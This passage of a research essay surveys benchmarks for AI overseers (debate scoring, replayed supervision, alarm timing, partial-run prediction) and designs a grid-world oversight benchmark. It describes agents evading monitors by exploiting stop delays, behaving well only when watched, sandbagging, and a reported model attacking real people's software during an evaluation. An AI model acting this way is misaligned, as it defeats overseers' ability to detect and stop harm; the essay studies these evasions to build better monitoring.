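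Their counterexample is a method in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. One of the models they tested chose the correct answer over 90% of the time, so the judge would be right over 90% of the time too, without providing any oversight. They propose measuring the agent score difference (ASD) instead:

ASD = log p_true − log p_false

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer after hearing an agent argue for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives to the incorrect answer after hearing an agent argue for that one. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. In the paper's example, the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, so the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. An agent trying to convince this judge does slightly better by telling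 the truth. If the judge believes everything, the ASD is log 1 − log 1 = 0.

The judge's average confidence in the right answer depends on how often the agent lies. In the same example, it is 0.8 if the agent always tells the truth and 0.4 if it always lies. The ASD is 0.29 in both cases, because it measures what the agent would gain by telling the truth, regardless of how often it does so. This makes the ASD useful to an overseer who worries that future agents will be less honest than current ones.

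They tried the measure on 100 school maths questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger 2024 models as the agents. To avoid infinite values, they used a different scoring rule, under which the ASD simplifies to 2(p_true − p_false) and can't exceed 2.

| Method | ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge decides alone | 1.24 |
| Judge hears one agent's argument | 1.23 |
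| Judge hears one agent and asks it questions, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Letting the judge question a single agent made results much worse, apparently because the agent had more chances to mislead the judge. Debate was the best method, but it was only slightly better than letting the judge decide alone.

The measure has two weaknesses when the agent being overseen has a bad target. First, the experimenters tell each agent which answer to defend, so the result depends on how well an obedient model imitates a deceptive one. Second, an average can hide a rare disaster. If the ASD is 1.4 on 99 questions and −2 on the hundredth, the average is still about 1.37, but an agent could lie successfully on that one question. Pallavi Sudhir and Kaunismaa themselves suggest looking at the worst case in future work.

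### Scoring an intervention by replay

In ReplayRCA, Canale and Soulis score an overseer by what its intervention achieves. Their agents do simulated office work for an online shop, such as issuing refunds and correcting stock levels, and a program checks whether the shop's records are right at the end.

Suppose an agent has failed, and a second model, the diagnoser, proposes a different action at step t. The benchmark restores the shop to its exact state before step t and carries out the new action, and the original agent continues alone. This happens five times. The agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway, so the benchmark also runs a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action at step t and continues, again five times. The score is

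causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

This estimates the intervention advantage, in percentage points of success. Without the placebo, a diagnoser would get credit for successes that were due to luck, because restarting the agent at a random step without correcting anything led to success 27.7% of the time.

In one example, an agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation at step 43. Seven diagnosers rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one out of five under the placebo, in which it repeated its own action. Their causal repair was 100 − 20 = +80 points. Another diagnoser changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The agent then failed every time, compared with three successes out of five under the placebo, so this diagnoser scored 0 − 60 = −60 points.

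Canale and Soulis kept only the 62 failures that recurred when the agent tried again. Of 13 diagnosers, Grok 4.7 had the highest average causal repair, +51.3 points (95% confidence interval +40 to +63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. The results don't establish a ranking, because none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Reasoning effort also differed between models, and Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points when it could reason for longer.

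Scoring against a label that marked the step most other models chose as correct would have ranked GPT-6 Astra first instead of eighth. Labels can also reward a trivial rule. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on some existing benchmarks. But when they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step, its causal repair fell from +45.2 to +28.1.

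### Explaining a failure and preventing one

The diagnosers had the complete record and knew that the run had failed. In the second part of ReplayRCA, a supervisor follows a run without knowing how it will end. Just before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor can allow the action or replace it. It can intervene only once, and doing so subtracts 5 points. The 87 runs included the same 62 failures and 25 runs that were going to succeed.

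| Supervisor | Repair on failing runs | False alarms | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best diagnosers but the weakest live supervisor. On the same 62 failures, it scored 14.5 points lower when supervising live than when diagnosing afterwards (p = 0.002). It detected that something was wrong, since it intervened in every failing run. But it often intervened early and told the agent to read a document or an order, so the agent still had to make the important decision itself and could repeat its mistake. The other three models tested in both roles showed no significant difference, so the gap may be specific to this model. Even so, a developer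 who chose a supervisor for its skill at diagnosing failures could have chosen the worst of the five.

ReplayRCA has the most convincing ground truth of these benchmarks, because it depends on neither a label nor a model's opinion. But its agents make honest mistakes and have no bad targets. The supervisor also has unlimited time, because the run pauses while it reasons. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced an average of 8,660 tokens (pieces of text) at each decision, yet the detection and evaluation times in the timing condition are zero here.

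The method also gets harder to apply as agents improve. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, 210 attempts produced only three failures that recurred, and none of them was stable enough to use.

### Measuring when an alarm comes

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, score detectors by when they raise the alarm. They used language models to write records of coding agents at work, based on 127 patterns of real security incidents. In some, the agent goes rogue, for instance by sending out secret data or creating a hidden way back into the system. Reviewers marked the first rogue step, s_r. A detector reads each record one step at a time and raises its first alarm at step s_d. The main measures are:

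- **Early intervention rate.** Among the rogue runs that the detector flags, this is the share in which s_r ≤ s_d ≤ s_r + 3.
- **Intervention gap.** This is the average of s_d − s_r over the same runs. A negative gap means that the alarm tends to come before the agent has done anything wrong.

If the agent goes rogue at step 8, an alarm counts as early only if it comes from step 8 to step 11. Under ordinary accuracy, an alarm at step 5 or step 20 would score the same as one in that range. The table gives results for 108 rogue runs and 108 harmless ones.

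| Detector | Rogue runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Gap in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 |
| Rules on 23 kinds of behaviour | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 |
| Language model (GPT-4.1 mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 |
| Text patterns, then the language model if unsure | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 |

The text patterns flagged most rogue runs, but an alarm at a random step would have had an early intervention rate of 0.24. The patterns mostly matched harmless code that came before the violation.

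The early intervention rate excludes rogue runs that the detector misses. Multiplying it by the share of rogue runs flagged gives the share of all rogue runs caught in time, about 85% for the language model and 20% for the text patterns. In the larger version of the dataset, only 8.1% of runs are rogue. At that rate, about 60% of the language model's alarms would be correct.

The three-step window is largely unrelated to the point of no return. The detector receives each action before the agent carries it out, so an alarm at s_r can prevent the violation. An alarm one step later still counts as early, even if the action at s_r deleted a database and the alarm is useless. If the agent is only starting to copy a large file at s_r, an alarm after five steps might still help, but it counts as late.

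The measure also gives no credit for detecting a bad target before the agent acts on it. If an overseer reads the target from the agent's internals at step 2 and the agent goes rogue at step 8, the alarm counts as premature, even though this is the early detection Colognese hoped for. The rule makes sense for detectors that see only actions, because the steps before s_r contain no violation, but it would be wrong for an overseer with access to the agent's internals.

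### How much of a run an overseer needs to see

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares what an auditor can find out before, during and after a run. Before the run, the auditor sees only the agent's configuration and has to spot permissions that the task doesn't require. During the run, it predicts failure from the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the record. Afterwards, it uses the whole record to try to detect the failure or name the step that caused it.

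Each detector's predictions are scored by the chance that it rates a failing run as riskier than a successful one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the minimum for a useful warning was set at 0.70. On 660 runs in which agents used tools to help a customer, no detector reached 0.70, even with the complete record of the run. On 376 programming runs, one detector reached 0.74 with only the first quarter of the record.

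That result may reflect run length rather than an early warning, because failed programming runs tended to be shorter. A model that used only the size of the record did at least as well, scoring 0.79. The experiment also defines a quarter of a run by the run's final length, so the size of the first quarter reveals how long the whole run will be, which a live overseer wouldn't know.

Zhao and colleagues found similar shortcuts elsewhere in their data. In one of the six sources of configurations, the permission the task needed always came first in the list, so a rule that flagged everything after the first item got a perfect score without using the names. They also planted faults in real runs, and in one version a simple check for traces of the editing found every fault. They now treat the tests with planted faults as diagnostics only.

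Finding the decisive mistake in a failed run is hard even with the full record. GPT-5.5 identified the right step in 45% of 126 failed runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so in 45% to 50%. An overseer that misses a mistake during a run may therefore lack the skill to find it, not just the information.

### What these benchmarks leave out

The table compares the main designs.

| Benchmark | Ground truth | What the overseer sees | What it may do | Score |
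|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of planted behaviours | the behaviour that the red team trained | conversations, sometimes activations | investigate, then guess | share of audits with a correct guess |
| Sandbagging game | performance with and without a password | transcripts, activations | investigate, later retrain | probabilities given to guilty and harmless models |
| Agent score difference | the correct answer | the agents' arguments | give a probability | advantage of truth over lies |
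| Live supervision by replay | the outcome of each continuation | the run so far and the next irreversible action | replace one action | change in success, minus 5 points per intervention |
| Timing of alarms | the first rogue step | the run so far | raise an alarm | share of alarms within three steps |
| Prediction from partial runs | whether the run failed | part of the record | give a risk score | how well the scores separate failures from successes |

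None of these benchmarks measures whether an overseer can identify a bad target from an agent's internals and stop the agent before the point of no return. The audits test whether an overseer can find something hidden in the model, but they set no deadline within a run. The tests of live supervision and alarm timing follow a run step by step, but they test for mistakes or visible violations and don't give the overseer access to activations.

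These benchmarks also don't measure the time the overseer needs. A method that takes an hour to read a model's activations can score as well as one that takes a second, if it stays within the limits of the audit. In the timing condition, that difference could decide whether the overseer succeeds.

The agents don't respond to the overseer's policy either. The replayed agents continue after an intervention but have no information about a supervisor, and the records of rogue coding agents are fixed text. The red team trained the sandbagging models in advance to hide their abilities. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a model that worked out its own strategy might be easier to detect, because it would have to reason about the strategy, or harder, because it could adapt. None of the benchmarks in the table tests an overseer against an agent that waits for an unchecked run before it misbehaves.

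Finally, these benchmarks provide little evidence about how cautious an overseer should be. Canale and Soulis tried several penalties for interrupting an agent, and the five supervisors ranked in the same order each time. But nobody varied the ratio of the harm from a missed violation to the loss from a false alarm, and that ratio sets the threshold for stopping an agent.

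## Turning the formal model into a benchmark

Colognese hoped that a refined version of the oversight model would help establish benchmarks, but did not design one around it. The new design below combines the model with the timing condition, goal recognition and intervention advantage. Its payoffs and error rates are illustrative, not measured. Only the rules for keeping a benchmark's results trustworthy come from published work.

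### What to fix

The benchmark needs a small world with a complete list of states, actions and rules. The two-goal grid is enough, with the harmless goal on the left and the bad goal on the right, each seven moves away. The designers also fix the list of candidate targets, the payoff for each outcome and the point of no return, which here is reaching the bad goal.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends freezing the environment at release, clearing leftover data between tasks and keeping the answers where the system under test can't reach them. Here the system under test is the overseer, so even a file name like "gem_seeker_3" would spoil the test by giving away the answer.

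Finally, the benchmark needs agents with known targets. A programmed planner's target is written in its code, so it is known exactly. A trained network is more realistic, but its target is harder to verify. A small world makes this easier because a computer can run the network from every possible starting arrangement. On a 9 by 9 grid, there are 511,920 ways to place an agent and two objects on different squares. Running them all shows where the network goes in every case, but not how it represents its target.

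### What to vary

| Condition | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Access to internals | none; activations; activations and weights |
| Sensors | every move visible; some squares hidden; late reports |
| Delay before a stop takes effect | 0 to 7 moves |
| Slack | 0, 2 or 4 moves |
| Share of agents with the bad target | 0.1%, 10% or 40% |
| What the agent knows about the overseer | nothing; that it exists; its exact rule |

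These settings give 1,944 combinations, which is manageable for simulated agents on a grid.

A benchmark should test a wide range of delays. In the summer of 2026, several AI models hacked real organisations while developers and evaluators were testing them. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that detecting the behaviour took at least several days, and in some cases weeks or months. A benchmark that paused the agent while the overseer was thinking would leave out the conditions in which these overseers failed.

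### What to score

The benchmark would report five numbers for each combination:

- **Time remaining.** This is the number of moves between the alarm and the point of no return, minus the delay. The overseer is in time only if the result is above zero.
- **Harm prevented.** This is the share of bad agents that the overseer stops in time.
- **False alarms.** This is the share of harmless agents that it stops.
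- **Regret.** This is the utility lost compared with an overseer that knows every agent's target.
- **Cost.** This is the computation and human attention used per run.

Detection and prevention need separate scores. *StepSafe* (2026), which tests monitors that can block an agent's next action, gives no credit for prevention if the monitor intervenes after the last preventable action. It also reports Youden's index, the share of bad runs flagged minus the share of harmless runs flagged. An overseer that flagged every bad run and no harmless ones would score 1, even if every alarm came too late. The index also weights a miss and a false alarm equally, so it doesn't suit an overseer for whom a miss is far worse.

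### Four overseers on the two-goal grid

Suppose 100 agents cross the grid with no slack, and 10 of them have the bad target. A harmless agent that finishes is worth 1, a bad agent that finishes is worth −20, and a stopped agent is worth 0. Every agent walks straight up the middle before turning, so its fifth move reveals its target, with two moves left.

One overseer watches behaviour and stops any agent that turns right. If the stop takes effect after one further move, all 10 bad agents halt one square short of their goal and the 90 harmless ones finish, for a score of 90. If it takes effect after two further moves, the bad agents reach their goal before they stop, and the score is 90 − 10 × 20 = −110.

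Another overseer reads the agents' internals before they move. It catches 90% of the bad agents but also stops 5% of the harmless ones. Its expected score is

90 × 0.95 − 10 × 0.1 × 20 = 65.5

This overseer can use all seven moves, so a delay of up to six moves doesn't change its score. The table also includes two overseers that use no information and one that knows every target.

| Overseer | Score, delay of 1 move | Score, delay of 2 moves |
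|---|---|---|
| Watches behaviour | 90 | −110 |
| Reads internals | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| Never stops an agent | −110 | −110 |
| Always stops the agent | 0 | 0 |
| Knows every target | 90 | 90 |

One extra move of delay drops the behaviour watcher from first place to joint last, even though its method and the agents stay the same. A developer who used a ranking based on the shorter delay could therefore pick one of the lowest-ranked overseers for a system that takes longer to shut down.

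The last row shows how much access to internals could improve the score. With a delay of two, an overseer that sees only behaviour has to decide by the fourth move, when all 100 agents still look the same. Its best option is to stop them all, which scores 0. Access to internals could therefore raise the score by at most 90 points, and the reader raises it by 65.5. With a delay of one, watching behaviour already achieves the maximum score, so even a perfect reader would add nothing.

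The overseer can also act on the reading without stopping anyone. Suppose the delay is two moves, but the overseer can cut it to one by preparing the shutdown in advance. It prepares for every agent that the reader flags, then waits for the fifth move. This stops nine of the ten bad agents and no harmless ones, for an expected score of 70. Preparing carries no penalty here, though it might in practice. The police patrol that set off before it knew the fugitive's goal gained time in the same way. A benchmark that allowed only "stop" and "continue" could not test this strategy.

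The reader's 65.5 is an average, and a single set of 100 runs could give a very different result. Only ten of the agents are bad, so there is a 35% chance the reader catches them all and a 26% chance it misses at least two. The standard deviation of the score is about 19 points. It would be better to test each overseer on thousands of agents of each kind, measure its two error rates, and use them to calculate its score for any mixture of good and bad agents.

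### Scores as a surface

The next table gives the score per 100 runs for different shares of bad agents.

| Share with the bad target | Watches behaviour, delay 1 | Watches behaviour, delay 2 | Reads internals | Always stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9 | 97.9 | 94.7 | 0 |
| 10% | 90 | −110 | 65.5 | 0 |
| 40% | 60 | −740 | −23 | 0 |

With a delay of two, watching behaviour is no better than never stopping an agent. But never stopping one is the best policy in the table if one agent in 1,000 is bad, because reading internals loses more through false alarms than it saves through correct ones. Reading internals becomes better once more than about 0.28% of agents are bad, and stopping every agent becomes better still above about 32%.

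A benchmark should therefore report scores for each combination of delay and share of bad agents, with separate sets of scores for the other conditions. Developers could then look up the scores for the conditions closest to their own. They would still need to estimate how many of their agents have bad targets, which is hard, but they could see from the scores whether the choice of overseer depends on that estimate.

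The comparison assumes that the reader always uses the same threshold. A reader that produced probabilities could stop fewer agents when bad ones were rare, and should do better at the top of the table. The benchmark could give overseers the true share of bad agents in some tests and a wrong share in others, to measure how much they depend on it.

### Agents that know the delay

So far, every agent has walked up the middle. There are 35 shortest routes to the bad goal, and in only one does the first step to the right come as late as the fifth move. If all the agents chose their routes at random, the behaviour watcher with a delay of two would miss only one bad agent in 35. Its expected score would be 84.3, compared with the reader's 65.5.

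If the bad agents know about the delay, they all take the one route that defeats the watcher, and the watcher's score falls back to −110. Their knowledge accounts for the difference of about 194 points, so the benchmark has to vary whether the agents know about the delay.

If harmless agents still choose at random, the overseer can respond by also stopping any agent that goes straight up for four moves. This loses one harmless run in 35 but catches every bad agent, whichever shortest route it takes, for an expected score of 87.4. If harmless agents prefer the middle route too, the same rule stops every agent and scores 0. The designers must therefore specify how harmless agents choose between equally good routes, which would be easy to leave out.

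In one version of such a test, a red team adapts the agents to each overseer, the overseer's developers respond, and the process repeats. In a world this small, a computer can also work out the agent's best response exactly, or solve for an equilibrium, as in inspection games.

### Making sure that a high score requires oversight

Zhu and colleagues call a task valid when a system can solve it if and only if the system has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Seven of the ten agent benchmarks they assessed had problems with task validity. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, for example, some requests were deliberately impossible, and doing nothing counted as success on them. As a result, an agent that returned empty responses succeeded 38% of the time and beat an agent based on GPT-4o.

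The score of 97.9 for never stopping an agent is misleading in the same way. Every set of results should therefore include the overseer that always stops the agent and the one that never does. Zhu and colleagues also recommend including an automatic solver to prove that the tasks are possible, and the overseer that knows every target does this.

Shortcuts can be harder to notice than this. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a program had to work out from data which variables caused which. The software that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method that exploited this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it.

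The two-goal grid has an obvious shortcut of this kind, since the bad goal is always on the right. An overseer could learn to stop agents that turn right without learning anything about targets. Mirroring half the grids would remove this shortcut. An overseer that reads the networks' internals might find subtler shortcuts. If the designers trained the bad networks for longer than the harmless ones, the overseer could learn to detect long training. Training the networks in pairs that differ only in their target would prevent this.

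Shao and colleagues measure the effect of a shortcut by subtracting the score without it from the score with it. In the five cases where they had both scores, the difference ranged from 0.447 to 1.00, mostly on scales from 0 to 1. The same check would work here. If a reader's score fell from 65.5 to 20 on mirrored grids, 45.5 points of the original score would have come from the position of the goal.

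A fixed set of worlds can also lead to overfitting, because developers can keep adjusting an overseer until it does well on those worlds. Generating new worlds for each test helps only if nobody can predict them. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent tried about 200,000 possible seeds (the numbers that start a random generator) until it found the one in use, and could then make the best choice every time. The organisers should keep the seeds secret and hold back whole types of target and network, as well as new layouts.

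### Planted and learned targets

The reader's error rates depend on how the bad agents acquired their targets. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 language models with planted behaviours. Even on unrelated text, the differences between each model's activations and those of the original model revealed the subject of the extra training. These traces were much stronger than ordinary training would leave, so a reader of internals could do better in a test that uses such models than in real use.

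The recommended remedy was to mix plenty of unrelated material into the training data. *The Model Organism Lottery* tried this with equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data, and the results were inconsistent. Across eight comparisons, a tool that answers questions about activations became clearly less accurate in two, became more accurate in two, and stayed about as accurate in four.

Passing the behaviour on to a second model had a larger effect. *The Model Organism Lottery* trained clean models on the outputs of models with planted behaviours. The same tool identified the behaviour in 16.3% of tests on these second models, compared with 41.1% on models trained directly, although both showed the behaviour about equally often. The paper recommends testing every method on models built in several ways.

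Planting can also make a reader look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* found that some training methods damage a model's general abilities. Across 19 models, a simple tool that translates activations into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). It is therefore hard to tell whether a score based on planted targets is too high or too low.

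In a small world, the designers could avoid planting targets. They could train many networks in mazes where the only yellow object is a line, as Langosco and colleagues did. They could then test every network on all the arrangements of lines and gems, and sort the networks by where they go. The bad targets would be real training errors with reliable labels, although only in very small networks.

### Agents that recognise the test

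An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test can make an overseer's results meaningless. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

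Anthropic measures test recognition by examining a model's activations during automated audits. It found signs in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts, and 36% of Opus 5.5's, that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. But cheema (2026) points out in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, that Anthropic gives little indication of how the models' behaviour changed, or by how much.

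A small world could measure this change directly. The designers could give each agent an extra input that is 1 when an overseer is watching and 0 when nobody is, and train some agents to seek the harmless goal at 1 and the bad goal at 0. They could also make the signal unreliable, to represent agents that can only guess whether they are being watched. If the signal were perfect, an overseer that only watches behaviour could not tell these agents from harmless ones in the runs it sees. An overseer with access to the agent's internals could set the input to 0 and check whether the agent's plan changes.

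Language models raise a different problem. They could easily guess that a toy grid is a test, so good behaviour there would be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Bad behaviour is more informative, even if the model says it believed that nothing was real. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model suspects a simulation.

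Recognizing a test can make a model look better or worse than it is. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина reports on an OpenAI study of models that tend to reason about the test itself, in *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. These models heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. A benchmark should therefore measure how test recognition affects each agent instead of applying a standard correction.

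### What a small world can and can't test

A small formal world avoids a common weakness of AI benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, which found that more than half used a contested definition of what they measured, or gave none. On the grid, "bad target", "in time" and "false alarm" all have exact definitions. The designers can also calculate the best possible score, so they can tell whether an overseer did badly because of its method or because the task was impossible.

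The case against using the grid as a benchmark rests on two of the criteria in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026). One is content validity, which means that a test covers everything it is supposed to measure, not just the parts that are easy to measure. The grid covers very little of real oversight. The possible targets are listed in advance, the harm happens in one recognisable step, and the agent can't copy itself, persuade anyone or find an unguarded way out. An overseer could get a perfect score without being able to handle an unlisted target, harm that isn't confined to one recognisable step, or an agent that can do any of those things.

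The other is criterion validity, which means the scores agree with some independent measure of the same ability. Nobody has yet checked whether this design has it. One test would be to run the same overseers on the grid, on trained maze networks and on replayed office tasks, and compare the rankings. Tools that need a language model's activations could not run on the grid.

The grid is therefore better suited to testing how overseers decide than how well they read targets. The error rates of 90% and 5% come from one reader and one kind of network, and there is no reason to expect them to hold for a language model. But the same calculation turns error rates, delay and payoffs into a decision for any agent, so researchers could measure the error rates on realistic agents and put them into the formal model.

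For example, suppose the payoffs are those above and 10 of 100 agents are bad. The language-model detector that Felicia and colleagues tested on records of coding agents would score about 76 if every correct alarm came in time, and about 55 if only alarms within three steps of the first violation did. The true score depends on the point of no return in each run, which those records don't include.
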